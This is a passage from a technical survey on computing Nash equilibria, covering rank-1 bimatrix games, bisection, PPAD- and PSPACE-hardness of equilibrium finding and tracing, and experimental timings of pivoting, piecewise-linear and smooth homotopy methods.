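Adsul and colleagues show the failure with the family of games whose path has three branches. The interval runs from −3 to 2, and the search may pick (row 2, column 2) both at λ = −3 and at the midpoint, −1/2. It then continues on the interval from −1/2 to 2, which excludes λ = −3, where the original game has its only equilibrium. Both conditions still hold, but the path no longer connects the equilibria at the two ends within the remaining interval.

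Choosing (row 1, column 1) at the start would have given the answer immediately. A rank-2 search would therefore need a rule for picking the right equilibrium at each λ. Such a rule is unlikely to be fast for all games, because there is evidence that the problem is hard for games of rank 2 or higher.

### PPAD and the hardness of higher ranks

The usual evidence that finding an equilibrium is hard involves a complexity class called PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994. Its model problem, END OF THE LINE, concerns a directed graph whose vertices are all the strings of n bits. With n = 200 there are 2²⁰⁰ vertices, far too many to write out, so two small circuits describe the graph. One computes a proposed successor for each string and the other a proposed predecessor. There is an arc from v to w if w is the proposed successor of v and v is the proposed predecessor of w. Each vertex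 then has at most one arc in and one arc out, so the graph consists of paths, loops and isolated vertices.

The string of zeros has an arc out but none in, so a path starts there. The task is to find any other end of a path. At least one exists, because the path from the zeros must end. PPAD contains all search problems that we can translate into END OF THE LINE in polynomial time.

The Lemke–Howson algorithm follows such a path, with the artificial pair as the string of zeros, so finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game belongs to PPAD. Chen and Deng, and Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, proved that every problem in PPAD also translates into finding an equilibrium. This second property makes the problem PPAD-hard, and the two together make it PPAD-complete. The better-known class NP fits less well because it consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to whether a game has an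 equilibrium is always yes. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem or proved that none exists.

*Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (Mehta, 2014) proves that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for games in which A + B has rank 3 or more. A related theorem proves the same for finding a symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric game of rank 6 or more.

This was surprising because Kannan and Theobald already had an approximation scheme for any fixed rank. Their algorithm finds strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, in time polynomial in L and 1/ε. Mehta points out that this was the first problem with such a scheme to turn out PPAD-hard. The two results are compatible because an exact equilibrium may require an ε with polynomially many zeros after the decimal point, which makes 1/ε exponentially large. Bisection avoids this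 problem at rank 1 because each extra digit of λ takes only a few more steps.

Mehta left the status of rank 2 open in 2014. Adsul and colleagues write that Xi Chen and Dimitris Paparas claimed in 2019 that solving rank-2 games is PPAD-hard too, but they cite a personal communication, not a published proof. If the claim is right, we can expect a fast algorithm only for games of rank 1 or lower.

Mehta also compared bimatrix games with simple stochastic games, in which two players and chance move a token along a graph, and one player tries to reach a target that the other tries to avoid. Finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game whose equilibria form a convex set is at least as hard as solving a simple stochastic game. In 2014 this looked like a barrier to solving these bimatrix games in polynomial time, because no polynomial-time algorithm was known for simple stochastic games. Kalai (2026),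 in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports one for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, a class that includes simple stochastic games. The comparison is therefore no longer a reason to think that these bimatrix games are hard, but it doesn't give an algorithm for them, because it only translates stochastic games into bimatrix games.

Matsui proved in 1996 that linear multiplicative programs, which have a product of two linear terms in the objective, are NP-hard in general. The bisection result does not contradict this, because for a rank-1 game we know the optimal value in advance and the two players' halves become dual programs. Neither is true of a general program of this kind. Adsul and colleagues suggest studying whether their approach extends to a larger class of such programs.

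### Finding a particular equilibrium

Finding an arbitrary equilibrium is PPAD-hard. Goldberg and colleagues show that finding the particular equilibrium at the end of the tracing procedure's path is even harder, under standard assumptions about complexity classes.

The difference already appears in the graph problem. Suppose the vertices are strings of three bits, and the arcs are 000 → 011 → 101 and 110 → 010. Any of 101, 110 and 010 solves END OF THE LINE, and we can check an answer by looking at its neighbours. In OTHER END OF THIS LINE, we must find the end of the path that starts at 000, which is 101. We can tell from the neighbours of 010 that it is an end, but not that it is on a different path from 000. To find that out, we may have to follow the path from 000, which can have up to 2ⁿ vertices when the strings have n bits.

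An equilibrium's probabilities also do not show which path it is on. In Wilson's game, all three equilibria pass the best-response test, but Lemke–Howson can reach only one of them from the artificial pair.

Following a path can take a very long time, but it needs little memory because we only have to remember the current vertex. The class PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it. A polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem would also solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that OTHER END OF THIS LINE is PSPACE-complete, but according to Goldberg and colleagues, nobody had used this fact to prove other problems hard.

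They state the tracing problem in terms of approximate equilibria. The input is a starting game, a final game, an equilibrium of the starting game and a number ε. The task is to find an ε-approximate equilibrium of the final game that is connected to the given one by a chain of ε-approximate equilibria of the games in between. They prove that this is PSPACE-complete even for two players, and note that asking for exact equilibria instead makes little difference to their results.

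The proof translates OTHER END OF THIS LINE into a pair of games. It first turns the graph into a geometric object:

1. Divide a cube into 2³ⁿ small cubes and give each one of four colours, 0 to 3. The colours are arranged so that the places where colours 1, 2 and 3 meet form lines, which follow the paths of the graph. One line starts near a corner of the large cube and stands for the path from the string of zeros.
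2. A line can end inside the cube only where all four colours meet. Turn the colouring into a continuous function F₁ from the cube to itself, in which each colour stands for a direction of movement. The function can have a fixed point only where the four directions cancel, which is at the end of a line.
3. Let F₀ be the function for a colouring in which all the inner cubes have colour 0. Its only fixed point is near the corner where the line starts.
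4. Follow the fixed points of (1 − t)F₀ + tF₁ as t goes from 0 to 1. The path leads along the line to its other end.

In the last step, only the final part of the path follows the line. Goldberg and colleagues use the intermediate value theorem to prove that this part exists, without computing where it begins.

The proof converts functions to games using earlier constructions, in which a game's mixed strategies carry out the arithmetic of a function. The starting game depends only on n, while the final game contains the circuits. We can read off the end of the line from the equilibrium at the end of the tracing path, so any fast way to compute that equilibrium would also solve OTHER END OF THIS LINE quickly.

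This starting game could seem artificial, because in Harsanyi's procedure the payoffs at t = 0 are the final game's payoffs against the priors. Goldberg and colleagues therefore also prove the result for methods whose starting game depends on the final game, including van den Elzen and Talman's, which follows the linear tracing path.

For Lemke–Howson, a hard instance has to be hard whichever label the user drops, so the proof puts two copies of the game inside a larger one. At least one copy does not contain the dropped label, and the final strategies in that copy are enough to determine the end of the line. Therefore, finding any one of the equilibria that Lemke–Howson could return is PSPACE-complete.

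This result is much stronger than the existence of long paths. Savani and von Stengel's hard games can still be solved quickly by testing the full support first. But if P ≠ PSPACE, as nearly all researchers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the Lemke–Howson equilibria of every game.

Goldberg and colleagues also construct examples in which a homotopy path reverses direction exponentially many times. A few returns to a larger weight on the prior might still be interpreted as second thoughts, but a reasoner who had to make exponentially many of them could not finish in practice. Harsanyi and Selten could answer that the procedure defines the rational outcome whether or not anyone can calculate it, but they would then have to stop interpreting the path as a process of reasoning, at least for games of this kind.

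The theorem concerns the worst case, so small games or games without such circuits may still be easy to trace. It also does not settle how hard tracing is in rank-1 games. The construction builds on games in which every equilibrium encodes some end of a line. If such games had rank 1, bisection would solve END OF THE LINE in polynomial time. Even at rank 1, bisection may find a different equilibrium from the one tracing selects. In the main example, bisection always ends at (row 1, column 1), while tracing from the prior p = (1/10, 9/10) and q = (11/20, 9/20) leads to (row 2, column 2).

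### Linear programming without counting digits

Bisection depends on fast linear programming, and the theory of linear programming changed in November 2026. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Khachiyan's result on the ellipsoid method showed that linear programs can be solved in weakly polynomial time. This means the number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the number of variables, the number of constraints and the number of bits in the data. If we write the same program with longer numbers, the method may need more operations, and each operation takes longer.

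An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations it performs is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints alone. No such algorithm was known for linear programming until OpenAI published one produced by AI on 24 November 2026.

One linear program solves a zero-sum game, so the number of operations now depends only on the number of rows and columns. For rank-1 games, each step of the bisection solves three or four linear programs, and with the new algorithm each of these takes strongly polynomial time. The number of steps still depends on the gap between breakpoints, which shrinks as the payoffs get more digits.

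A second bound on the number of steps does not depend on the number of digits in the payoffs. Each step removes from the interval the branch or breakpoint that contains the midpoint, so a path with K breakpoints needs at most 2K + 1 steps. Payoffs with many digits can therefore slow the search only if the path has many breakpoints. But K can be exponential in the number of strategies, so neither bound is polynomial in the number of rows and columns alone. A strongly polynomial algorithm for finding one equilibrium of a rank-1 game would need a better way to choose λ than taking midpoints, or a better bound on the number of midpoints the search has to take. This does not affect Adsul and colleagues' theorem, because its time bound already depends on the number of bits and it needs only a weakly polynomial solver.

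On the same day, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a path of polynomially many edges connects any two corners of a polyhedron. The textbook simplex method moves along edges from corner to corner, so no pivot rule can make it polynomial in the worst case. This is another reason the proof for bisection needs a different kind of solver. Earlier in the year, Natura (2026), in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*, had proved that short routes exist if the steps need not follow edges. For a polyhedron given by m equations and nonnegative variables, on the order of m² log m steps are enough if each step can use a larger set of directions than the edges, called circuits.

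The disproof has little practical effect. According to Huiberts, the smallest polytope in the construction has dimension 10^(10^19), and real simplex programs do not stay exactly on corners. They shift the constraint bounds slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that versions of the simplex method with such shifts run in polynomial time.

### Listing equilibria when there are few of them

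The list of equilibria can be exponentially long, so it is fairer to compare the running time with the length of the list. Adsul and colleagues call an algorithm output efficient if its running time is polynomial in the combined size of the input and output, and ask whether such an algorithm exists for rank-1 games.

Their own sweep is output efficient for breakpoints, since the work per breakpoint is polynomial. It is not output efficient for equilibria, because the path can be long and have few crossings. We can see this in the three-strategy game by reversing a. With a = (27, 9, 3) and the same A and b, player 2's payoffs become

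B = [153 432 1296; 54 81 0; 18 54 −567].

The path is unchanged, since it does not depend on a. Along its seven branches, x^T a is greater than λ until the branch on which both players choose strategy 2, where it equals 9. For λ > 9, it is smaller than λ. The sweep goes through all seven branches and therefore reports a single equilibrium. Bisection finds the same equilibrium in two steps, jumping from 15 down to 45/4 and then moving up from 57/8 to 9, but it cannot show that there are no others.

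For general bimatrix games, an output-efficient algorithm would imply P = NP. Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium. We could decide this by running an output-efficient algorithm for as long as it would need to list a single equilibrium. If it had not finished by then, the game would have more than one.

No such argument is known for rank 1. Adsul and colleagues think finding a second equilibrium of a rank-1 game might be NP-hard, even though finding the first is easy. If it is, no output-efficient algorithm exists for rank-1 games either, unless P = NP. The known examples with exponentially many equilibria do not help decide this, since an output-efficient algorithm may take exponential time on them.

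Ickstadt and colleagues construct general games in which all or nearly all corners of one player's best-response region belong to equilibria. On these games, no method that lists every equilibrium can be much faster than *lrsNash*, a program that goes through all the corners for one player and looks for matching corners for the other. This lower bound comes from the length of the list, so it does not apply to games with long paths and few equilibria.

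*Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games* (2025) restricts the payoffs differently, by requiring A and B each to have low rank. On ten random 500 × 500 games with both matrices of rank 2, the method took about 10 seconds per game on a desktop computer to solve a reduced version. In a rank-1 game, only the sum A + B must have low rank, and A can be any matrix. The method therefore does not answer Adsul and colleagues' question, although the two classes of games overlap.

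Judging by its titles, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) of AI-produced results doesn't appear to contain an answer either. It lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science up to 7 October, and none of the titles mentions rank-1 games, Lemke–Howson or the tracing procedure. One group is a PCP theorem for PPAD, a type of theorem researchers use to show that even approximate solutions are hard to find.

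### Smoothed analysis

Worst-case examples may be so special that any small change to the payoffs destroys them. Smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced to explain the speed of the simplex method, formalizes this idea. It measures the expected running time when random noise of moderate size is added to every number in the worst possible data. For certain linear programs with a parameter, the expected number of pieces on the solution path is polynomial.

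Adsul and colleagues expect that the same may be true of the path in a rank-1 game. If so, the expected number of equilibria and the expected time to list them all would also be polynomial. Earlier proofs do not carry over directly, because they assume constraints of the form Ax ≤ 1, with the same constant on every right-hand side, and the program for the game has a different form. Adsul and colleagues left the necessary analysis to later work.

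The rank-1 game with 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria need not contradict this hope, even though its equilibria survive fairly large payoff errors. Those errors are proportional to each payoff, so the zeros stay exact, whereas smoothed analysis adds noise of the same typical size to every payoff. With n = 10 and p = 3, noise of one millionth of the largest payoff is about 3,500, which swamps the small payoffs and makes the zeros nonzero.

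A proof would have to use the rank of A + B, because general games can have exponentially many equilibria even after smoothing. In the coordination game with n strategies, for example, all 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria survive noise of the same size in every cell if it is well below 1/n. In rank-1 games, the noise would have to change A, a and b separately so that A + B remained a product ab^T.

Chen, Deng and Teng proved that finding even one equilibrium of a general game remains PPAD-hard under smoothed analysis. Random noise destroys the exponentially long Lemke–Howson paths in Savani and von Stengel's games, because these paths depend on payoffs of very different sizes. Adsul and colleagues note that nobody knows whether other games keep such long paths after a random change.

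## Computer experiments

Pivoting programs usually finish quickly on the games that researchers have tried. The obstacles are mostly payoff tables too large to store and, with more than two players, paths too curved to follow exactly.

### Tracing on game trees

For games described by a tree of moves, von Stengel and colleagues measured how the tracing algorithm behaves on two descriptions of the same game. The first is a payoff table whose rows and columns are the players' complete plans, except for choices that a plan itself makes irrelevant. These tables grow quickly, since a player with ten separate two-way choices has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans.

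The second description, the sequence form, assigns a probability to each sequence of a player's own choices. The same player then has only 21 unknowns, two for each choice between a and b and one for the empty sequence. These probabilities satisfy simple linear equations. At each choice, the probabilities of the sequences that continue with a and with b add up to the probability of the sequence that leads there. The conditions of the tracing procedure stay linear, so the same pivoting steps can be used.

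In the test games, two players alternate and have two options at each move. Each knows every earlier choice except the one the other has just made. The payoffs are random integers from 1 to 100, and the program traced each game from 100 priors, one with equal probabilities at every choice and the others random. These are the averages on a 400 MHz Pentium:

| Moves per play | Tree nodes | Plans: system size | Pivots | Seconds | Sequences: system size | Pivots | Seconds |
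|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 6.6 | 0.001 | 16 | 14.6 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 63 | 26 | 10.0 | 0.017 | 52 | 45.8 | 0.142 |
| 6 | 127 | 146 | 14.8 | 0.71 | 100 | 94.1 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 255 | 386 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 196 | 191.8 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 511 | 33,026 | – | – | 388 | 397.6 | 49.8 |
| 9 | 1,023 | 98,306 | – | – | 772 | 983.8 | 464.3 |

The plan version needs fewer pivots because one pivot can change several choices at once. But each pivot updates the whole system, and with eight or more moves the system is too large to store. The two versions almost always found the same equilibrium, except when they broke ties differently.

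In the sequence form, the number of pivots stays close to the size of the system, as it does for the simplex method on zero-sum games. At nine moves it is 27 percent above the system size, but only ten games of that length were tested. Von Stengel and colleagues estimate that doubling the tree multiplies the running time by about eight. The measured factors for the last four doublings are 6.3, 6.7, 8.3 and 9.3, so the factor was still rising at the largest trees.

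Part of that growth comes from the arithmetic. Lemke's algorithm is numerically unstable with floating-point numbers. At each pivot it has to determine which variable reaches zero first, and when two are close, a small rounding error can select the wrong one and change the path. The program therefore stores all entries as integers of any length with a common denominator. This avoids rounding errors, but the integers get longer as the tree grows, which slows each pivot.

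The number of pivots was always odd, as in the main example, which took three. This pattern remained unexplained, and Lemke–Howson does not have it.

The equilibrium found in these runs also depends strongly on the prior. At nine moves, 100 priors led to an average of 98.9 different equilibria per game. Many of them differ only in choices that play never reaches, and they produce 22.4 different outcomes on average. Since 100 priors can find at most 100 equilibria, we can infer little from these averages about how many equilibria the larger games have.

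### Lemke–Howson on random payoff tables

For *An Experimental Analysis of Lemke-Howson Algorithm* (2008), Codenotti, De Rossi and Pagan wrote their own program because Gambit does not report pivot counts. They mainly tested games whose payoffs are independent random numbers from the same interval. For 20 strategies per player, they made about 7.5 million runs. The most common number of pivots was 2, but a quarter of the runs took 34 or more, and a few took over 200.

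Paths with two pivots end at a pure equilibrium, as in Theobald's game. In these games, a given label has such a path with probability 1/20, because the dropped strategy must be the best response to its own best response.

The choice of label greatly affects the path length. Codenotti and colleagues also ran the algorithm with every label and kept the shortest path for each game. These paths averaged about 2.8 pivots at every size, and the longest in 100,000 games with 40 strategies per player took 12. They are short in large part because many games have a pure equilibrium, which the algorithm reaches in two pivots if it drops the label of the equilibrium's row. An n × n random game has one pure equilibrium on average, because each of its n² cells is an equilibrium with probability 1/n², and about 63 percent of large random games have at least one.

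Because the best label is not known in advance, Codenotti and colleagues try the labels in turn and abandon each path after 10 pivots. If every path is cut short, the program follows the last one to its end. With this method, the total number of pivots on random games grows linearly with the number of strategies, and a 1,200 × 1,200 game took 58 seconds on average. With a single label and no pivot limit, the practical maximum was a few hundred strategies.

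They describe the average length of those unlimited paths as roughly a polynomial of degree seven in the number of strategies, n. The average can hardly grow like n⁷, because it would then be 78,125 times as large at 100 strategies as at 20, and their 700,000 runs at the larger size would have needed more than 500 billion pivots. More likely, a curve of degree seven fits the averages at the sizes they plotted.

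How well the shortcut works depends on the type of game. A second set of tests varied the correlation between the two payoffs in a cell from −1 (zero-sum) to 1 (identical payoffs). With 20 strategies per player, the average number of pivots rose steeply as the correlation fell below zero and peaked at −0.7. When the correlation is negative, a cell that is good for one player is usually bad for the other, so pure equilibria are rare. A random zero-sum game of this size has one with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion. The equilibria that the algorithm found at −0.7 also had larger supports, and Codenotti and colleagues doubt that any method of switching labels would help there.

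The tests provide little evidence about worst cases. Switching labels works only if some label has a short path, and no label has one in Savani and von Stengel's games. Goldberg and colleagues proved that finding the traced equilibrium is PSPACE-complete by using games whose payoffs encode a circuit. Random payoffs practically never encode one, so even millions of fast runs on random games are no evidence against the result.

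These tests also do not cover the sweeps over ξ and λ, because a game with independent random payoffs almost never has rank 1 if each player has three or more strategies. Both Theobald and Adsul and colleagues support their methods with proofs and worked examples, not timings. One could easily design an experiment that draws A and b at random, counts the breakpoints, and reuses each path for many different vectors a, since the path does not depend on a. This would also be a first test of Adsul and colleagues' expectation that the average number of breakpoints grows only polynomially.

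### Why a third player bends the path

Suppose three people can each volunteer for a task. Everyone gets 1 if at least one person volunteers, and volunteering costs 1/2, so a volunteer always ends up with 1/2. If each of the others abstains with probability w, a player who abstains gets 1 − w² on average, because the task fails only if both of the others abstain too. In the equilibrium where all three mix in the same way, volunteering and abstaining give the same expected payoff, so w² = 1/2 and w = 1/√2, or about 0.707.

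All payoffs in this game are simple fractions, but the equilibrium probability is irrational, so pivoting on fractions cannot compute it exactly. If the cost is c, the equilibrium condition is w = c with two players and w = √c with three. As c changes, the equilibrium moves along a straight line with two players but along a curve with three, because the three-player payoff contains the product of the two opponents' probabilities.

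### Straight pieces

Herings and van den Elzen approximate the curved problem with a piecewise linear one. They divide the space of all pairs of t and strategies into small simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles. They compute the payoffs exactly at the corners and interpolate linearly inside each simplex. The tracing path of the interpolated problem consists of line segments, which pivoting follows from simplex to simplex.

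The volunteering game illustrates the interpolation error. If we compute w² only at w = 0, 1/2 and 1 and connect the points by straight lines, the condition w² = 1/2 gives w = 2/3. The payoff from abstaining is then 5/9, so a player who volunteers gets 1/18 less than by abstaining. With points spaced 1/4 apart, the result is w = 0.7 and the difference falls to 0.01. Herings and van den Elzen call a strategy combination an ε-Nash equilibrium if every strategy a player uses has a payoff within ε of the best one. Their method finds such an equilibrium for any ε > 0 if the simplices are small enough.

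They also prove that the whole computed path approaches the tracing path as the simplices shrink, if the tracing path is unique. This matters because an algorithm that only guarantees an approximate equilibrium at the end could find a different equilibrium from the one tracing selects.

In their 2006 survey, Herings and Peeters run the method by hand on their two-player example, with a prior under which player 1 is indifferent at the start. They divide the space into 48 tetrahedra and reach the end in 13 steps. The run shows that the method handles ties, but with two players one would use exact pivoting instead.

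### A smooth path and its timings

The tracing path has kinks wherever a strategy enters or leaves a support. Herings and Peeters (2001), in *A differentiable homotopy to compute Nash equilibria of n-person games*, remove these kinks with a change of variables. Each pure strategy has a number α. If α is positive, the strategy is played with probability α². If α is negative, the strategy is unused and its payoff is α² below that of the best strategy.

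The complementarity condition then holds automatically, because α cannot be positive and negative at once. The squares also make the path smooth, since both α² and its slope are zero at α = 0. The program therefore no longer has to switch between systems of equations for different supports, and standard software for following smooth curves can trace the path.

Herings and Peeters used the Fortran package Hompack. For each game size, they drew five games with random payoffs between 0 and 1 and started from a prior giving all strategies equal probability. They then tried five random priors on each of five games. The last column of the table gives Andrew McLennan's estimates of the average number of equilibria in random games of the same size.

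| Players | Strategies each | Cells in the payoff table | Mean seconds | Equilibria found with five priors | Estimated number of equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 256 | 104.9 | 4.0 | 82 |
| 3 | 8 | 512 | 179.9 | 2.8 | 356 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,024 | 519.4 | 4.6 | 879 |
| 4 | 6 | 1,296 | 442.5 | 4.8 | 2,037 |

Herings and Peeters conclude that games with many players and few strategies are harder to solve than games with few players and many strategies. Much of the difference is probably due to the size of the payoff table, because the running times rise roughly with the number of cells. The averages are also rough, since they come from only five games per size. For four players with four strategies, the standard deviation (108.2 seconds) is larger than the mean. Some games are easy because the best responses to the prior already form an equilibrium,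 while others have long, winding paths.

With four or five players, almost every new prior leads to a new equilibrium. However, these priors are random, whereas Harsanyi and Selten compute theirs from the payoffs, and the experiment does not test how sensitive their theory's selection is to small changes in the game.

The program stops when its equations hold to within 10⁻⁴, which checks that the endpoint is close to an equilibrium but not that it is the equilibrium at the end of the tracing path. In the main example, the tracing path and the separate curve through the other two equilibria come arbitrarily close to each other as q₁ approaches 3/5. Unlike exact pivoting, a method that moves in steps of finite length can cross from one to the other there and still end at an equilibrium.

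### Logit paths

McKelvey and Palfrey call the points on their path quantal response equilibria. This path is also smooth, and along it players start by choosing at random and make fewer and fewer mistakes. In the logit version, a strategy with expected payoff π has probability proportional to e^(γπ), where γ measures how precisely the players choose. For almost all games, a single path leads from γ = 0 to one Nash equilibrium.

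In the main example, let x₁ be the probability of row 1 and y₁ that of column 1. The conditions are

ln(x₁/(1 − x₁)) = γ(2y₁ − 1) and ln(y₁/(1 − y₁)) = γ(4x₁ − 1).

At γ = 0 both probabilities are 1/2. For small positive γ, the second condition pushes y₁ above 1/2, and the first then pushes x₁ above 1/2. The path cannot return to y₁ = 1/2, because x₁ would then also be 1/2 and the second condition would fail. It therefore ends at (row 1, column 1), the only equilibrium where both probabilities exceed 1/2. Tracing with uniform priors also selects this equilibrium. At γ = 1 the probabilities are about 0.66 and 0.84, and at γ = 3 they are about 0.95 and 0.9998.

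All strategies have positive probability along the path, so it has no kinks. The difficulty is at the end, because the path reaches the equilibrium only as γ goes to infinity. In the example, the probability of row 2 is about e^(−γ) once player 2 has settled on column 1, so it falls to 10⁻⁴ at γ ≈ 9.2. If the two rows differed by only 0.01 in payoff, γ would have to be a hundred times larger.

According to Herings and Peeters's survey, experimental economists often use the model because it predicts people's behaviour well. They are often interested in a finite γ, which they can estimate from data, so every point on the path is useful to them. Gambit includes *gambit-logit*, which computes these paths, and *gambit-lcp*, which implements Lemke–Howson. In Codenotti and colleagues' tests, the 2007 version of Gambit failed to solve a considerable share of games larger than 100 × 100 within the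 limit of 120 seconds, but this is weak evidence about current versions.

### Smoothing the tracing procedure

In stochastic games, play moves between states, and the players' choices affect the next state. In 2004, Herings and Peeters extended linear tracing to stochastic games in which players discount future payoffs. The path leads to a stationary equilibrium, where strategies depend only on the current state. The later logarithmic stochastic tracing procedure adds logarithmic terms like Harsanyi's to the payoffs to keep the path smooth.

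In *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, Hou, Cao and Dang (2025) directly test whether such terms help. They extend the sequence form to any number of players and compare three paths to perfect equilibria, which use linear tracing, logarithmic tracing and what they call a logarithmic barrier. The barrier keeps strategies away from zero probability but does not mix in a prior as tracing does.

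They generated 20 random games for each size and gave all three methods the same random starting point. A run failed if it exceeded a limit on steps or time. In the first type of game, three players take turns and do not see the move just before their own. The failure rates include the following:

| Moves per play | Options per move | Logarithmic barrier | Linear tracing | Logarithmic tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
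| 5 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 7 | 2 | 0% | 70% | 25% |
| 8 | 2 | 20% | 95% | 25% |
| 4 | 5 | 25% | 95% | 30% |
| 4 | 6 | 80% | 100% | 95% |

The logarithmic terms help here. Hou and colleagues write that the barrier method never failed in their tests, but their own results for the largest games include failures.

In the second type of game, some players know the full history and others know only their own earlier choices. Linear tracing failed in at most 5 percent of these games at any size. With ten moves and ten options per move, its median time was 45 percent below that of the barrier method, and it also had the lowest median with four, six and eight options. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on what the players know when they move.

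The first type of game has almost the same structure as the trees that von Stengel and colleagues used, but with three players instead of two. Both have 256 possible endings when there are eight moves with two options each. Exact pivoting solved the two-player games in 50 seconds on average on a 400 MHz Pentium. The best smooth method failed on a fifth of the three-player games, even on a far newer server. The comparison is rough because the programs and time limits differ, but it is consistent with the curved paths of three-player games being harder to follow than the straight paths of two-player games.
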